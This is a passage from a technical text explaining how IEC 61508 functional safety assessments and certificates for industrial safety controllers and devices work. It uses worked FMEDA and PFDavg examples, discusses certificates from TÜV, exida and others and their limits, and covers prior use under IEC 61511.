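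IEC 61508 lists techniques in long tables and grades each one by SIL. As Lundteigen explains, a developer must use the mandatory techniques and must give a reason for omitting a "highly recommended" one. Project management and documentation are mandatory for hardware design at every SIL. The developer also chooses at least one measure from a list that includes well-tried components, simulation, inspections and formal (mathematical) methods. Two manufacturers can therefore comply in quite different ways.

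Effenberger lists twelve measures for the S7 F/FH, including structured design, inspection of the specification and functional testing, and judges in a single sentence that they were effective enough. The report on the newer family has the same list, except that "project management" replaces "safety management". Siemens may well have developed both families the same way, but a buyer can't tell from such a list how well its engineers applied any of the measures.

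The assessor sees more, but still only samples. A signed record shows that a design review took place on a certain day, but it is much weaker evidence that the reviewers understood the design or had enough time to think about it.

### How an FMEDA works

For the hardware analysis, the manufacturer submits circuit diagrams and parts lists, and often its own draft calculation. The usual method is an FMEDA, which has five steps:

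1. List every component in the circuit.
2. Take each component's failure rate from a database and divide it among the ways in which the component can fail.
3. Work out what each of these failures would do to the safety function.
4. For each dangerous failure, determine whether the device's diagnostics would detect it.
5. Add up the rates in each category.

Suppose a relay has a failure rate of 50 FIT and its contact welds shut in 40 per cent of failures (both figures are invented). If the safety function needs the contact to open, those 20 FIT are dangerous, and they are undetected unless something monitors the contact. A break in the relay's coil opens the contact, so it is a safe failure.

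*Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Hochhaus, 2018) reports exida's analysis of the 9270 switching repeater from the German company R. STAHL. This small module electrically isolates a proximity switch from the controller that reads it, so that the switch can operate safely where explosive gas may be present. Its safety function is to switch off an output relay when the input signal requires it.

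exida examined eight configurations of the module, which differ in the type of contact, the load and whether the module inverts the signal. The first has these failure rates:

| Category | FIT |
|---|---|
| Safe, detected | 6 |
| Safe, undetected | 165 |
| Dangerous, detected | 7 |
| Dangerous, undetected | 55 |
| Total | 233 |

A further 87 FIT have no effect on the safety function, and exida leaves them out of the total. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

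(6 + 165 + 7) / 233 = 178 / 233 = 76%

Almost all of the 178 FIT are safe failures, so this figure does not indicate good diagnostics. The diagnostics detect only 7 of the 62 FIT of dangerous failures, or 11 per cent. Hochhaus gives 9 per cent, which does not match the formula and rates in the same report, but the discrepancy does not affect the safe failure fraction.

If the owner tests the module every year, the simple formula gives:

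PFDavg = 55 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 / 2 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

This result is in the SIL 3 band. In a worked example for another configuration, Hochhaus makes the more cautious assumption that the yearly test finds 95 per cent of the dangerous undetected failures and that the rest accumulate over ten years. Applying this assumption to the first configuration raises the result to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is still in the SIL 3 band.

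The analysis depends heavily on its inputs. R. STAHL's specification called for component failure rates from a Siemens database, and R. STAHL and exida carried out the analysis together. The rates are for an average temperature of 40°C, and Hochhaus suggests multiplying them by 2.5 at 60°C. The figure of 55 FIT applies only if the installer includes a fuse to protect the relay contact from welding.

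### Why the architecture limits the repeater to SIL 2

A device must also pass a second hardware test, for hardware fault tolerance, however low its failure probability. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults an arrangement can have and still perform its function. It is 0 for a single repeater and 1 for two separate repeaters if either can trigger the shutdown alone.

Under Route 1H, the more common way of applying this test, the permitted SIL depends on the fault tolerance, the safe failure fraction and the complexity of the device. Type A devices, which usually include valves and relays, are simple and have well-known failure modes and enough failure data. All other devices, including most controllers and smart sensors, are Type B. The table is adapted from Lundteigen.

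| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The repeater is a Type A device with a safe failure fraction of 76 per cent, so a single repeater can be used in functions up to SIL 2. To reach SIL 3, the plant would need two modules. One version of the repeater has two output relays, but Hochhaus rules out using them as a redundant pair because they share components.

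Even without this limit, the repeater would be a poor choice for SIL 3, because it alone would use about a quarter of the failure probability allowed for the whole function, which also includes the sensor, controller and valve. exida allows such a module 15 per cent. Hochhaus gives the resulting limit for SIL 2 first as 0.001 and then, correctly, as 0.0015. The error matters because the configuration in the worked example, tested every three years, has a failure probability of exactly 0.0015.

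Lundteigen compares the architectural limits to brake pads. Manufacturers may use optimistic failure rates, and the limits stop a designer from removing a backup device because of a calculation alone. That is a good reason to have a limit, but the safe failure fraction is an odd basis for one. If R. STAHL added parts that caused another 317 FIT of false trips, the fraction would rise to 90 per cent and the table would permit SIL 3. Dangerous undetected failures would still occur at 55 FIT, and the plant would have more needless shutdowns.

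The rule is much stricter for controllers. A single Type B controller needs a safe failure fraction above 99 per cent for SIL 3, which explains why Siemens put effort into comparing two forms of the program. TÜV SÜD reports that the newer family's fraction is far above 99 per cent. Emerson's DeltaV SIS controller is a Type B device, and exida's certificate for it, *DeltaV SIS Smart Logic Solver*, also allows a single unit at SIL 3 under Route 1H.

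Route 2H replaces the safe failure fraction with operating experience. According to Lundteigen, it requires a fault tolerance of 1 at SIL 3 and none at SIL 2 in low demand, so a single repeater could reach only SIL 2 by this route as well. The manufacturer has to show extensive, well-recorded use in similar conditions and calculate with a failure rate that allows for uncertainty, for example at 90 per cent confidence. There is no agreed minimum for operating experience, but exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate that, and a change to the hardware or software could invalidate the record.

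### An FMEDA is not a certification

Manufacturers often publish FMEDA reports with a SIL printed beside the failure rates, and a buyer could mistake one for a certificate. Hochhaus describes the FMEDA as one step towards a functional safety assessment. Schulze and Aschenbrenner (2024) do the same in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, a newer exida report on a device that drives solenoid valves. The "SIL 2" in the R. STAHL report means only that the hardware satisfies the architectural limits. A device also needs a suitable systematic capability, and the complete safety function must meet its probability target.

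Another of Hochhaus's examples, unrelated to the R. STAHL module, shows how far certified parts can fall short of that target. A function that guards against a high liquid level has a SIL 3 certified sensor, a SIL 3 certified controller and a valve assembly made of certified parts. With perfect yearly tests of the sensor and valve and a service life of five years, its PFDavg is 0.0068, within SIL 2. With 25 years of service, less thorough tests and imperfect maintenance, it rises to 0.058, within SIL 1. Nearly all of the increase comes from the valve. exida sells the software that produced these figures and recommends it over simpler formulas, but its main point, that the assessor of a single device cannot know how well a plant will test it, holds for any method of calculation.

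The published hardware analysis results for the Siemens controllers are much less informative. Effenberger writes in one sentence that multiple faults, accumulated faults and common cause failures (one cause disabling several channels) do not lead to a loss of safe functioning. The report on the newer family repeats this sentence word for word. Neither report has a table like exida's. Siemens publishes failure probabilities for its components in a separate document, so engineers can use the figures but cannot follow how they were derived.

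### The software review

For software, the manufacturer submits the requirements, design documents, source code, coding rules, test results and a list of development tools. The assessor checks the chosen techniques against the tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508, reads samples of the code and looks for requirements that no test covers.

Many of the techniques aim to keep programs simple enough to check. At every SIL, the standard highly recommends a strongly typed language, in which the compiler can catch values of the wrong type. Developers should avoid features that are hard to verify, such as pointers, recursion and unconditional jumps. At SIL 3, the standard also highly recommends static analysis, which examines the code for errors without running it, and tests that take every branch of the program at least once.

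Some manufacturers build such rules into the tools they give plant engineers. Lundteigen describes the programming editor for ABB's AC 800M safety controller, which TÜV SÜD has certified. Engineers may write SIL 3 functions as block diagrams or in a restricted text language without loops, but they may use sequence charts only up to SIL 2. If they break a rule, the editor either shows a warning or refuses to load the program.

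A review of this kind is good at finding forbidden constructions and missing tests, but less good at finding a rare timing error in code that follows every rule, especially if the assessor reads only part of the code. Effenberger lists software analysis among the tests that the S7 F/FH passed, but the results include no findings about the controller's own code.

### Why software gets a grade and no failure rate

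Component databases don't list failure rates for programming mistakes. A controller could run for decades in one refinery while an identical one fails within a week in another, because only the second refinery produces the inputs that trigger a mistake.

The standard therefore rates software only by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. This rating also covers mistakes in the hardware design. A device in a SIL 3 function normally needs SC 3, and adding identical devices does not make up for a lower rating. Hochhaus gives the example of three SC 2 pressure transmitters, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. The arrangement tolerates a broken transmitter but does not meet SIL 3.

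A manufacturer can reach a systematic capability by one of three routes:

- Under Route 1S, the manufacturer follows the standard's requirements throughout development. Siemens used this route to reach SC 3 for the S7 F/FH.
- Under Route 2S, the manufacturer relies on proven-in-use evidence, which must show that dangerous systematic failures are sufficiently unlikely.
- Route 3S is for existing software that its developers did not write to the standard. The manufacturer assembles the missing evidence afterwards, for example by documenting the design, analysing the code and running new tests.

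Route 1S gives the assessor the most to examine, because developers record the evidence as they make their decisions. Route 3S may be the only practical choice for useful older software, but later work cannot supply evidence of design discussions that never took place. According to Genorma, Part 3 of the third edition incorporates a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. The IEC has also revised its guidance on proven in use, adding explanations and examples.

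Showing that a program is proven in use requires a great deal of operation. If a program's dangerous failure rate were λ per hour, the chance of it running for T hours without a dangerous failure would be e^(−λ × T). To rule out a rate of λ with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so T must be at least 3/λ. The upper limit of the SIL 3 band for continuous operation is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Ruling out that rate requires 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years of operation by one device.

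A popular controller can reach that total with a few thousand units. But users must notice and report every dangerous failure, the software must stay the same, and future inputs must resemble past ones. The last condition is especially hard for safety controllers to meet, because they read normal values most of the time and so have the least operating history in rare emergencies.

### Does a good process make reliable software?

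Two papers from 1993 raised a basic objection to claims of very high software reliability. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that no practicable amount of testing could demonstrate failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. They also considered running several independently written versions of a program, but this does not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take an equally impracticable amount of testing.

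Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failure, the chance that it will survive the same time again is only about one half. They also doubted that evidence of good development practice could provide the missing confidence, since nobody had established how strongly such practice affects reliability.

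This objection applies to systematic capability. The techniques required for SC 3 are stricter than those for SC 2, but the standard contains no evidence that the resulting software fails one-tenth as often, as the SIL bands suggest. A team can also follow every required technique and still misunderstand what the plant needs.

The case for the standard also starts from the premise that nobody can measure such low failure rates before a product goes into service. A regulator or buyer can then either insist on methods known to remove mistakes or do without programmable equipment. Static analysis finds uninitialised variables, for example, and a strict programming language prevents some errors. Grading the process makes these precautions compulsory, though it doesn't measure how many mistakes remain.

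The standard covers the software itself as well as the paperwork around it. The 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on the properties the techniques should produce. In the current edition, these properties include correctness, simplicity and predictable behaviour. An assessor can check the code directly for some of them, and fault injection and functional tests provide further evidence.

Demonstrating reliability through testing is also less difficult for many process plants than for aircraft, which were the main concern in 1993. For a low-demand function at SIL 3, the target is fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support a claim that the function meets this target, with 95 per cent confidence. A test laboratory can run 3,000 simulated emergencies, although making them representative of real ones is difficult.

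This argument is a convincing reason to require the techniques, but a much less convincing reason to treat SC 3 software as though it had a known failure probability in the SIL 3 band. Engineers usually leave software errors out of a PFDavg calculation, so the result covers only some of the possible causes of failure.

### Fault injection and environmental tests

The assessor works mainly with documents until fault injection testing, in which a tester deliberately causes a fault and checks whether the controller reacts as the manufacturer predicted. The tester might cut a communication line, short a component or change a value in memory. The manufacturer supplies the test equipment, a sample of the product and the list of expected reactions. The assessor selects faults and either carries out the tests or watches the manufacturer do so.

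Effenberger lists fault simulation among the completed tests and describes the reactions to faults in detail. For instance, if the processor's self-test finds a fault, the processor stops sending valid messages and the output modules switch to zero. Such tests can expose a wrong assumption in the hardware analysis. But no tester can try every combination of fault and timing, and the public report does not give the number of faults injected. For the R. STAHL repeater, Hochhaus assumes that fault insertion tests can confirm the analysis.

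Environmental tests expose the product to heat, cold, vibration and electrical interference. For the S7 F/FH, an accredited Siemens laboratory did the electrical safety and environmental tests, and an accredited test centre tested for electromagnetic interference. TÜV SÜD reviewed the documentation "for completeness" but did not carry out these tests itself. Complete documentation can still describe a poor test, so buyers rely largely on the laboratories and their accreditation bodies for this part of the assessment.

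Tests are commonly run in the manufacturer's laboratory, which already has the equipment and expertise. Some of these laboratories have outside supervision. For example, UL Solutions (2025) recognised a Siemens laboratory in Amberg under an international scheme for customers' test facilities, with a UL company as supervisor. Still, the testers work for the company that wants the product to pass, and a check for completeness would probably not reveal that they had chosen an unusually good sample.

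### The safety manual, the report and the decision

The manufacturer also submits the safety manual. The assessor checks that it contains the conditions on which the analysis depends, such as test intervals, permitted configurations and response times. For the S7 F/FH, the "manual" is a list of eleven publications. An assessor can confirm that a necessary warning appears somewhere in them, but a review against the standard can easily overlook whether a technician will find it during a night shift. exida says it also evaluates how usable a product is and how likely people are to misuse it by accident, as its advisory council of end users had urged.

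Once the manufacturer has resolved the findings, the assessors write their reports. The manufacturer normally reviews a draft because it can readily spot factual errors, though this also gives it a chance to argue about the wording. Siemens reviewed a draft of the S7 F/FH report in April 2016, and TÜV SÜD made corrections afterwards. R. STAHL reviewed exida's report before its release.

The certification decision is formally separate from the testing. TÜV SÜD Rail tested the Siemens controllers, while a sister company, TÜV SÜD Product Service, acted as the certification body. TÜV Rheinland has separate accreditations as a certification body, a testing laboratory and an inspection body. The person who makes the decision works mainly from the assessors' report and can notice gaps in its reasoning, but would struggle to notice a product fault that the assessors missed. The certificate refers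 back to the report. TÜV SÜD's *EC Type Examination Certificate* (2026), for a safety product from the German manufacturer Pilz, includes the report and user documentation as mandatory parts.

### Safety cases and checklists

Certifiers differ in how they record their reasoning. A checklist report marks each requirement as met or not met. The certifier exida argues that a certificate with a report of general compliance does not satisfy IEC 61508, because the standard requires a demonstration that the product meets every clause. So for each project it prepares a safety case, which lists all the requirements and gives the argument and evidence for each.

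For the requirement to control software changes, a checklist might contain a tick and a procedure number. A safety case should explain how the procedure prevents an untested change from reaching customers and point to records of actual changes. Another engineer can then disagree with a particular step in the explanation, which makes a safety case considerably more useful when a defect appears later and someone has to find out why the assessors missed it.

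Whoever writes a safety case sets out to show that the product complies and may neglect evidence that it doesn't. Someone working through a plain checklist is less likely to skip an awkward requirement. exida's method partly combines the two, since its safety case follows the list of clauses. However, exida's description of the method is also advertising, and the quality of each safety case depends on the assessor who wrote it.

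TÜV SÜD's public reports on the Siemens controllers give conclusions but little of the argument behind them. The full reasoning may be in the technical reports, of which there are two for the S7 F/FH and seven for the newer family, so the public reports don't show that TÜV SÜD works only from a checklist. exida's public documents are short too. *IEC 61508 Assessment* (Medoff and Yozallinas, 2018) covers the DeltaV SIS controller in 24 pages, which leaves little room for a separate argument on each of the hundreds of items in exida's checklist. A buyer who wants to judge the reasoning has to ask the manufacturer for the full safety case or technical report, and the manufacturer can refuse.

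## What a certificate states and what it leaves out

On 31 October 2006, TÜV Rheinland certified version 10.2.1 of the TRICON, a safety controller for process plants. Triconex, part of the Invensys group, made it in Irvine, California. The NRC's public files include both the certificate and the supporting test report, so anyone can compare the two. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/EZ 105.06/06* (2006) is one page long, but a plant engineer needs several other documents to use it properly.

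### The TRICON certificate

The type designation is "TRICON Version 10.2.1". Triconex may put the test mark only on products identical to the one TÜV Rheinland tested, so another release needs its own approval.

The architecture is "2oo3" (two out of three) with diagnostics. Three channels process the same inputs, and the controller acts on the result that at least two of them agree on. Plant operators can choose between two modes. In "3-2-1-0" mode, the controller keeps running after the first and second channel failures and shuts down only at the third. In "3-2-0" mode, it shuts down at the second. The first mode avoids some needless shutdowns, but once only one channel is left, the controller has no other channel to compare it with.

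The intended applications are process control, burner management, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas systems. As with the Siemens controllers, the safe state must generally be the one without power. The pressure trip meets this condition if a spring closes the valve whenever its solenoid loses current, because a cut cable then closes the valve too. TÜV Rheinland makes an exception for fire and gas systems, where the controller may have to switch on equipment such as a pump. If the controller has an internal fault in such a system, it raises an alarm and either turns its outputs off or holds them as they were. Neither output state starts the pump, so the plant depends on somebody responding to the alarm.

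TÜV Rheinland lists nine standards, starting with the 2000 text of IEC 61508. Most of the others deal with furnaces, boilers, fire alarms, electromagnetic interference and the general design of programmable controllers. IEC 61511 is an odd entry, because most of its requirements apply to the plant and no controller can meet them by itself. Its inclusion presumably means that the TRICON suits a plant that follows IEC 61511. None of the nine is a cyber security standard. A later model, the Tricon CX, has a separate cyber security certificate, ISASecure's *Certificate 968/CSA 1000.01/23*.

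The certificate gives the result as "suitable for safety related applications up to SIL 3", with the condition that the user must take account of the test report, the safety manual, the user manual and the current list of approved modules and software. The certificate does not include a failure rate, test interval or temperature limit, so nobody could design a safety function from it alone.

### The test report behind the certificate

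The 13-page test report covers less than a reader of the certificate would guess. It covers changes to a system that TÜV Rheinland had already approved, plus two new modules, one for analogue inputs and one for digital outputs. For the rest of the controller, TÜV Rheinland relied on its own earlier reports, which go back to 2001, so a reader has to find those to learn how the main processors passed.

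The inspectors assessed Triconex's work in Irvine over three days in January 2006 and five in September. They reviewed the manufacturer's failure analysis and software design, and watched tests of the new modules. For every fault that Triconex assumed or inserted, the controller either detected it or shut down. TÜV Rheinland adds that the results relate only to the samples tested.

The inspectors watched tests of the new output module in September, but the hardware requirements on their document list are dated 7 October, and the module's software design is dated 26 October, five days before the certificate. Triconex must have had earlier drafts, since it had a working module to test. But IEC 61508 expects requirements to come before design and testing, and the public report does not explain why these documents are dated after the tests.

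The report also gives no PFDavg for the TRICON. The inspectors checked a Triconex spreadsheet into which each plant enters its own configuration. It assumes yearly proof tests, repairs within eight hours, and a common cause for 1 per cent of failures. A plant that tests every three years will have a higher PFDavg than these assumptions imply, although the same certificate applies.

### Two newer certificates

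exida (2021) certified Emerson's DeltaV SIS controller in two pages. The certificate separates two claims that TÜV Rheinland merged in 2006. "SC 3 (SIL 3 Capable)" refers to Emerson's development process, and a second line gives the limits of the hardware. There is also a table of failure rates. For functions that act by cutting power, the parts common to all of them have a dangerous undetected failure rate of 3 FIT, and an analogue input adds 0.006 FIT. With yearly tests, this gives a PFDavg of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, just over 1 per cent of what SIL 3 allows for an entire safety function.

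According to the certificate, the controller "will perform the configured safety logic" and run its diagnostics in the specified time. The plant configures that logic. If a programmer writes the wrong logic, a controller that executes it correctly still does what exida certified. exida also requires the user to verify the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) and the architectural limits for each application.

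TÜV SÜD's *EU-Type Examination Certificate No. M6R 020132 0315 Rev. 00* (2026) covers the PNOZmulti 2, a configurable machine controller from Pilz. On the same day, TÜV SÜD also issued a voluntary certificate and one under the old Machinery Directive, all based on the same test report. The technical details are in a 23-page list of modules, where the rating often depends on how a module is wired. On a typical input module, a pair of inputs that monitor the same signal can serve a SIL 3 function, while a single input can usually serve only a SIL 2 function.

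The difference is greater for relay outputs. For one module, the list gives a failure probability of 8.34 × 10⁻⁶ for a double relay output and 3.86 × 10⁻² for a single one, which is more than 4,000 times as high. The single output reaches only performance level c, the middle of the five grades in ISO 13849. An engineer could therefore fit a module certified for "up to SIL 3", use its single output, and build something much weaker.

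Opinions differ on how much detail a certificate should contain. Intertek, which sells assessments, says in *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) that a certificate should include failure rates, PFDavg, test intervals and assumptions. The 61508 Association prefers one or two pages that refer the reader to the safety manual, because a number without its conditions can mislead. The Pilz relay module supports the Association's view, since no single figure describes it. But a page as bare as the TRICON's gives buyers no way to compare products. exida's short table, with its reference to the safety manual, seems a reasonable compromise.

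### What TÜV Rheinland attested and what it left to the plant

In October 2006, TÜV Rheinland's inspectors judged that version 10.2.1 of the TRICON, when used as the safety manual requires, met the relevant requirements of the listed standards for functions up to SIL 3.

The test report divides the requirements of IEC 61508 between the manufacturer and the user. TÜV Rheinland assessed the design of the controller, while the end user is responsible for specification, planning, operation, maintenance, validation and modification. Manufacturers tell their customers much the same. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Concept*, which describes another controller that TÜV Rheinland has approved, assigns the user responsibility for the sensors and actuators, the application program, access control and the functional test.

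The table lists what a controller's certificate leaves out and, for each omission, a mistake that could follow in the pressure trip even if the controller were perfect.

| Outside the certificate | Possible mistake in the pressure trip |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The team overlooks a second line that can also fill the vessel |
| Choice of safety function | The trip closes the feed valve, but a runaway reaction inside the vessel keeps raising the pressure |
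| The user's program | A programmer disables the trip for a test and forgets to restore it |
| Wiring and configuration | An electrician connects the sensor to a module without safety approval |
| Sensor and valve | The buyer chooses a valve that cannot close against full flow |
| Maintenance | Technicians postpone the yearly valve test |
| Other versions | A technician fits a spare module with unapproved firmware |
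| The whole safety function | An engineer assumes that a SIL 3 controller makes the function SIL 3 |

The exclusions are mostly sensible. TÜV Rheinland could not have examined every refinery that might buy a TRICON, and the plant's own functional safety assessment is supposed to cover what the certificate leaves out. But that assessment takes only a few days, and a team that has seen "SIL 3" on the controller's certificate may be tempted to rush through the rest.

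### Why the version list matters

Checking the version means checking hardware and firmware revisions as well as the number on the certificate. TÜV Rheinland's *AADvance V1.41 System* (2022), a revision list for a Rockwell controller, gives the approved hardware revisions of each module, the matching firmware builds, the programming tools and the revision of the safety manual. Some older processor modules are acceptable only after a firmware upgrade.

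Between July 2019 and November 2022, TÜV Rheinland issued five revisions of this list without changing the certificate number, and the approved safety manual went from revision N to revision Q. A plant that filed the certificate and an early list in 2019 would have had an outdated safety manual by 2021.

The current list may also contain new restrictions. TÜV SÜD's *EC-Type Examination Certificate No. M6A 020132 0248 Rev. 02* (2023) covers another Pilz system, the PSS 4000, and its accompanying version list dates from July 2026. For some releases of the programming software, the list includes a warning that certain comparisons between number types can impair the safety function. Engineers may use those releases only if their programs avoid such comparisons. The certificate itself does not include this restriction, only an instruction to consult the current report.

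### Conditions in the safety manual

All of these certificates apply only if the user follows the safety manual. TRICON owners must follow Triconex's Safety Considerations Guide and write their programs with version 4.1 or later of the company's programming tool. Rockwell's controller can run ordinary control tasks alongside the safety task, but only the safety task may carry out safety functions.

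According to the 61508 Association's checklist, a manual should also identify any features that the plant must not use for safety, such as certain interfaces or displays. It should give the environmental limits, the service life, the longest permitted test interval and any extra diagnostics that the plant has to provide. The Association also mentions some less obvious hazards. Adding to a program can lengthen the controller's scan time and therefore the function's reaction time. A maintenance technician may force a signal to a fixed value, which disables part of the function until someone removes the override.

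If a plant breaks one of these conditions, the certifier's judgement no longer applies to its installation, even though the certificate remains valid and the controller looks the same. The certifier doesn't visit the plant, so only the plant's own engineers, or an assessor who has read the manual closely enough, can catch the violation.

### A SIL 3 controller in a SIL 2 function

The arithmetic of a complete safety function gives another reason not to read too much into a controller's rating. Suppose the pressure trip has one sensor with a λDU of 200 FIT, one valve with a λDU of 1,000 FIT, and a controller with a PFDavg of 1 × 10⁻⁴. These figures are illustrative. With perfect tests every year, the formula λDU × T / 2 gives:

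| Element | Calculation | PFDavg | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 200 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 / 2 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 16% |
| Controller | Given | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% |
| Valve | 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 / 2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 82% |
| Whole function | Sum | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 100% |

The total is in the SIL 2 band, although the controller may have a SIL 3 certificate. A controller that never failed would reduce the total by only 2 per cent. Testing the valve every month would reduce it far more, but the total would still be about 1.3 × 10⁻³, just short of SIL 3, because the sensor alone accounts for most of the total that SIL 3 allows.

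If the valve fails three times as often as its data sheet suggests, perhaps because the fluid is dirtier than the manufacturer assumed, its PFDavg rises to 1.3 × 10⁻² and the total to 1.4 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year, the plant can then expect the trip to fail about once in 71 years, instead of once in 187 as originally calculated. A valve failure rate slightly more than twice the original is enough to lose SIL 2, even though the controller and its certificate haven't changed.

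The pattern also holds for a more elaborate design. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a function with three pressure transmitters, duplicated controller modules and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The valves account for 81 per cent of a total PFDavg of 1.3 × 10⁻³, and the controller for less than 0.2 per cent. Duplicating the valves has limited benefit because the calculation assumes that 10 per cent of valve failures have a cause that disables both. With more realistic assumptions about proof testing, the total rises to 3.4 × 10⁻³.

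The 2 per cent share understates how much the controller's certificate matters, because these calculations leave out software mistakes. Such a mistake could disable every trip in the plant at once, while a stuck valve disables only one.

### Certificates that mislead

The 61508 Association's 2022 guidance warns that a certificate's small print can cancel out its headline claim. One of its examples is a level sensor that needs software to work. The manufacturer may ask the certifier to leave out Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, or the assessors may find that the software doesn't comply. In either case, the Association thinks the certifier should refuse a certificate and issue only a report of its findings. A certificate for the hardware alone would be accurate, but a buyer could easily assume it covered the whole sensor.

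Many valves and relays have no software, so their certificates can properly omit Part 3. For example, exida (2024) certified a valve controller from Emerson's TopWorx brand to Parts 1 and 2 only. This may be proper, since exida classes the controller as a Type A device, but the buyer should still check the safety manual to see whether the safety function uses any software.

In the same certificate, the dangerous undetected failure rate depends heavily on the configuration. It is 250 FIT with one pilot solenoid and 323 FIT with two, but only 2 to 5 FIT if the plant supplies a solenoid from another manufacturer. The low figures presumably exclude failures of that solenoid, which the plant would have to add. A calculation that used only the 2 FIT figure would therefore understate the failure rate of the complete device.

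The Association recommends that any figures on a certificate refer to a single device with a yearly proof test, so that manufacturers can't advertise a best case. It also warns that one product line may contain modules with different ratings, and that some combinations may achieve no SIL. Some certifiers state such limits on the front page. Sira Certification Service rates one device up to SIL 2 as a controller but up to SIL 3 as an indicator, and adds that the plant must still verify the whole system.

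When a certificate relies on proven-in-use evidence, the Association recommends that buyers challenge both the manufacturer and the certifier, even if the certificate is accredited. In its view, this route suits people who can closely observe the device in its final application, which a manufacturer or certifier often cannot do.

Company certificates are perhaps the easiest to misread. exida (2022) certified the functional safety management of one Pepperl+Fuchs product group in Mannheim, which makes interface modules. The certificate has the usual exida layout and the words "SC 3 (SIL 3 Capable)", just like a product certificate, but according to its restrictions it makes no statement about whether any Pepperl+Fuchs product complies with IEC 61508. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/FSM 103.21/25* (2025), for Phoenix Contact, has a similar disclaimer. An organised company is more likely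 to develop a good product, but neither certifier examined a product for these certificates, so a salesperson can't use them to answer a question about a particular module.

A certificate without a safety manual is a more basic problem, because the buyer cannot know the conditions. The manual doesn't have to be a single document, but the Association insists that its information be available to anyone who may use the device. The Association also describes a misunderstanding in which some certifiers believe they have sold a simple certification service, while the manufacturer believes it has bought the functional safety assessment that IEC 61508 requires.

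### Mistakes in the documents

Several of the documents above contain errors. exida's certificate for the valve controller lists Route 1H for the hardware on its first page and Route 2H on its second. These are different ways of justifying the hardware, so a buyer would have to ask which one applies. TÜV Rheinland dated the Phoenix Contact certificate 13 January 2025, but it cites a report dated 25 November 2025. The TRICON report gives the firmware of the new output module as build 92 in one place and build 90 in another.

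TÜV SÜD's list for the PNOZmulti 2 gives a failure probability of 6.80 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for a single input on one base module. No electronic device is that reliable. The list also gives the input's hourly failure rate, 7.75 × 10⁻⁹, and a service life of 20 years. Multiplying the rate by the service life in hours and halving the result gives 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, so someone evidently typed the exponent as "40" instead of "04".

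Such slips don't mean the assessments were poor. An engineer would notice the impossible probability at once, but a spreadsheet would accept it and effectively remove the input from the calculation. The two build numbers are more troublesome, because a certificate applies only to particular versions and a buyer can't tell from the report which build is correct.

### The case for certificates

The 61508 Association judges that certification is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing freedom from systematic failures. Pepperl+Fuchs tells its customers that a certificate is no more trustworthy than an assessment and contains no more information. The company has exida do most of its calculations because, it says, customers find them more convincing than its own.

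The customers have a point. TÜV Rheinland received and archived the TRICON's source code. Its report lists 41 main documents, including design specifications, test plans and failure analyses, and only three of the 41 are user guides. A refinery buying a few controllers would have had little chance of seeing the other 38.

Even a limited outside review is better than the manufacturer's word alone. The inspectors could ask for a missing test or reject a weak design, and according to the report, they had Triconex correct contradictions in its documents. Intertek advises buyers to ask for the report behind the certificate. Even if they are refused, they learn how much of the review they haven't seen.

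### Prior use as an alternative

Plant operators can rely on their own experience with a device (prior use) instead of a certificate if they meet detailed rules in IEC 61511. Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, explains these rules in a podcast. The work needed to meet them depends mainly on how much of the device the user can program.

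A smart pressure transmitter is one of the easier cases. The manufacturer has fixed its program, but the user may be able to change hundreds of settings, including the signal it sends when it detects a fault. The plant has to identify the settings that affect safety and confirm that each one is right, including any left at the default. The plant's experience with the transmitter must also come from similar conditions. Years of good service in clean natural gas are poor evidence that it will work well in dirty refinery gas. For SIL 3, the plant must carry out a further assessment that includes systematic faults in the software.

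An ordinary programmable controller is much harder to justify, and the standard rules it out for SIL 3. Even for SIL 1, the plant has to list the dangerous failures of every part, from the power supply to the input cards, and add protection against them. Marszal describes three measures that are nearly always necessary:

- The program sends a pulse to an external timer on every cycle. If the processor hangs, the pulses stop and the timer cuts power to the field devices.
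- Each input goes to two separate channels, and the program shuts the process down if they disagree.
- The plant wires each output back to an input, so that the program can check whether the output really switched off.

The manufacturer of a certified safety controller has already built in equivalent protection. A plant that uses an uncertified controller must also show that the controller's embedded software has a good history, and must prevent unauthorised changes.

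SIL 2 requires a formal assessment with eleven further measures. The program has to check that its steps run in the right order and that nobody has altered the code. Marszal thinks the tests with changing inputs would take hundreds of hours and a second controller to simulate the plant. The plant must also obtain evidence of the coding standards behind the embedded software, which only the manufacturer can supply, so prior use does not entirely avoid the problem of confidential design files. The last measure is documented fault insertion, which Marszal calls "absolutely insane" because it demands knowledge of the controller's circuit boards that nearly all control engineers lack.

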